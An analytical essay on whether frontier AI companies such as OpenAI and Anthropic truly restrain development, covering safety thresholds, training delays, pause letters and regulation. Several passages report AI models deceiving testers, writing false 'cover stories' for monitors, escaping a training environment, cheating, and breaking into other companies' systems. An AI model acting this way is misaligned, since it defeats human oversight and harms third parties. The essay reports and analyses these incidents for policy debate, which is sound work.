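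The timing of Microsoft's announcement is some evidence against this account. Fortune (2025) reports that the company's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and limited how large a model it could train. Microsoft set up the team once those restrictions ended. It seems to have started building as soon as it was able to, but it also had a commercial reason, since it depended heavily on a partner that was becoming a competitor. The contract is also a small example of restraint, because it kept one of the world's richest companies out of the race for several years. However, Microsoft gave up less than it seems, since it could sell OpenAI's models in the meantime.

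All four developers can therefore name a goal other than capability. Most of these goals are so broad that almost any new capability would serve them. "Benefit humanity", for example, wouldn't help an engineer decide which model not to train.

### What would make them stop

Under the written thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach this level. The company launched Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

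So this threshold determined what OpenAI had to add before a release, but didn't make it abandon the model. That may be reasonable, just as a faster car needs better brakes. But if every threshold works like this, the framework can only affect how a company goes ahead, not whether it does. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also turned the pressure claim into a company rule by writing that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

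Altman and Brockman go further in the November proposal. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to loosen each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that the post doesn't specify the limit, name anyone to check it or set a penalty for breaking it. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a comment that uses the post's title, *People must remain in control of the future*.

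That criticism is too harsh on OpenAI's conduct, though perhaps not on the text. By its own account, OpenAI halted the training and testing of its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of the closed environment where the company was training it. The escape made the company stop for a time, "at a real competitive cost".

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is right, people may already be losing the ability on which OpenAI wants to base the first limit.

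Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if he and his colleagues came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. No single finding is likely to establish that. A researcher who discovers that a model has deceived its testers, for example, can always conclude that the testers need better methods. A condition that a particular model must meet is more useful, because a test can show that the model doesn't meet it.

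Suleyman holds that companies shouldn't create things they cannot control, as Gao (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*. The principle is sound, but a company may learn whether it can control a model only after creating it. Google DeepMind's published framework, like OpenAI's, sets levels of capability at which the company should add protections. Hassabis has also endorsed the principle that humans must always control AI. As with the other three, the principle is much more definite than any account of what evidence would show that someone had broken it.

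### What they measure

OpenAI proposes to measure progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

Perplexity measures capability, so it is the right kind of measure for a limit on capability. It does not measure whether people have become more empowered. It may also be a poor limit, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Mills describes reinforcement learning as one of the main causes of recent progress. If developers agreed to limit perplexity, they would have good reason to put more effort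 into reinforcement learning, which Mills's sources also blame for teaching models to cheat.

Anthropic can't directly measure whether it has lowered the overall risk from AI, since nobody can observe the world without Anthropic in it. Amodei uses others' adoption of its practices as a proxy, and he can point to at least one apparent success. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and later that month a voluntary White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

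Investors use other measures, such as revenue. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei published his essay, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Revenue shows that customers find a model useful, but it is only loosely related to the treatment of disease and hardly related at all to the risk of catastrophe. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Amodei anticipates this concern in his essay, writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice.

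### Building, internal use and release

The public calls for restraint differ in which act they would restrict. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the heads of these four developers did not. The prohibition would apply to building superintelligence, whatever the builder meant to do with it, but not to building less capable AI.

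The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asked for less. It asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. But its signatories were closer to the work. All 1,134 of the original signatories, including Amodei, worked at companies building frontier models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed.

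The signatories wanted companies to have the option of slowing down together with their rivals, which no company has by itself, but they weren't asking anybody to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

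Over the following months, the two companies held some things back themselves.

| 2026 | Step | What the company held back | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models | Training and testing | Sale of existing models |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Work on later versions |
| November | Anthropic disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Building | Smaller-scale research |
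| November | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for each new frontier model | Use in research on more capable models | Other internal use |
| November | Anthropic disclosed a pause in launching new frontier models | Release | Internal use |

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

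The cancellation counts as restraint here because the model was feasible, finished and attractive to customers. But the restraint lasted only several weeks and applied to one version. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before the cancellation, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It could also have kept using the cancelled version inside the company.

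The record is weakest on internal use. Mills's sources say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. Staff have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

A company that keeps its best model to itself can still do a great deal with it, including harm. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. In July, Axios reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had got onto the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other people. Its staff were exposed to a system that OpenAI had not offered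 to anyone.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also sets out different safeguards for each stage. The company contains models in closed environments during research, tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it sells them. Both companies accept that holding back a release is not enough. The 14-day wait is unusual because it limits the internal use that may matter most, using each model to make a better one.

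### What a six-week delay is worth

Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). He says no incident prompted the delay, which he calls "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

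Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a much smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working while the large training run waits, so they will presumably have better methods when it starts.

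Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic applied it to each new model throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. He estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months, assuming it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. He stresses that these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

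Delaying one company by a week does not delay the technology by a week, so Amodei may be right about the delay to Anthropic and Lifland about the delay to AI as a whole. But if six weeks without pretraining also sets Anthropic back by only a few days, the company lost less progress than Amodei suggests. The delay would then be weaker evidence of sacrifice, and it would also be evidence that developers could delay more often without losing much progress.

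If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, that could also help, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. By the same calculation as for a year's delay, a delay of two and a half days would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in 20,000.

Outsiders can't easily check that the delay is real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. That is some protection, but only if an employee is willing to speak. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could give better evidence, if the company lets them publish what they find.

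Even with these doubts, the delays count against one form of the pressure claim, which is that developers can't slow down while others race. Developers have often said this, but in the autumn of 2026 two of them slowed down slightly without a law or treaty requiring it. It helped that both had reasons to slow down at about the same time. Neither has yet shown that it would hold back for a year while the other went ahead.

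### Whether regulation would serve the companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has made two objections. In September, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. In November he called Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from small ones.

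Sacks's question about permission is a good one, because a developer that thinks its next model is too dangerous to train can decline to train it. Anthropic's delay came after he asked. But a company that stops alone may only change who finishes first. Amodei answers that only a law can ensure everybody complies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes this answer and Suleyman's statement that "there is no path forward without regulation".

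In his argument about capture, Sacks says that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big developer with one family of models can absorb, but that they would be unworkable for the many small custom models businesses are adopting. He is right about fixed costs in general, but how far his point applies depends on who has to pay them, and Amodei is proposing rules for frontier developers. A legislature could exempt small models, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

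Anthropic may well gain from such a law. Large drug companies probably gain from the cost of clinical trials, but patients are still better off with the trials. We should therefore judge the rules by what they would prevent. Amodei's proposal would let the government block the training of new models as well as their release, which a company interested only in keeping out competitors would be rash to suggest. A cynic could answer that Amodei expects the government never to use this power.

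The companies have had little occasion so far to show whether they mean it. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that their September warnings ran into political intransigence in Washington. The accord they signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary, and by early December there was no new law. A developer that sincerely wanted to slow down with its rivals would ask for binding rules, but an insincere one might too if it expected never to get them. Once Congress had a bill with a real chance of passing, only the sincere developer would lobby to keep the strict parts.

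### The case against a general pause

Amodei wants AI development to go more slowly but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely.

The argument about authoritarian states is another form of the pressure claim, and it is strongest against one company or country stopping alone. A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated it with a hypothetical in which things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if anybody else does. Stopping would then be a bad bet for Anthropic. However, Anthropic could stay in the race and still lose. If it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the chance that things go well is about 67%, only seven points better than if it had left. Its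 presence would do no good if the extra competition lowered every developer's chance of a good outcome by about seven points.

These numbers also depend on the assumption that somebody will build it, which a general pause is supposed to prevent. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international agreement. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. So he accepts that the pressure claim may turn out to be true after negotiation, but he doesn't treat it as a reason to skip negotiating. Truman's advisers did when they left a test ban off the president's list of options.

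A pause could still do harm. It would postpone any cures, and it might give a less careful government time to catch up if the agreement failed. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a pause by the United States alone could erase that lead within a year. Lifland accepts this risk in his plan because he thinks the lead is too short anyway.

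They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei thinks that with the right choices we can make the risks "very small", and his proposals are mostly for America. Lifland thinks this will take many years of slower progress, more time than any American lead could provide, so he sees no safe way forward without China. If Amodei is right, many lives would be lost during a long pause for a small gain in safety. If Lifland is right, waits of 14 or even 90 days are useful mainly as practice. Mills's report supports Lifland's view, since her sources say the gap between what models can do and how well people can control them is growing. Anthropic's own head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".
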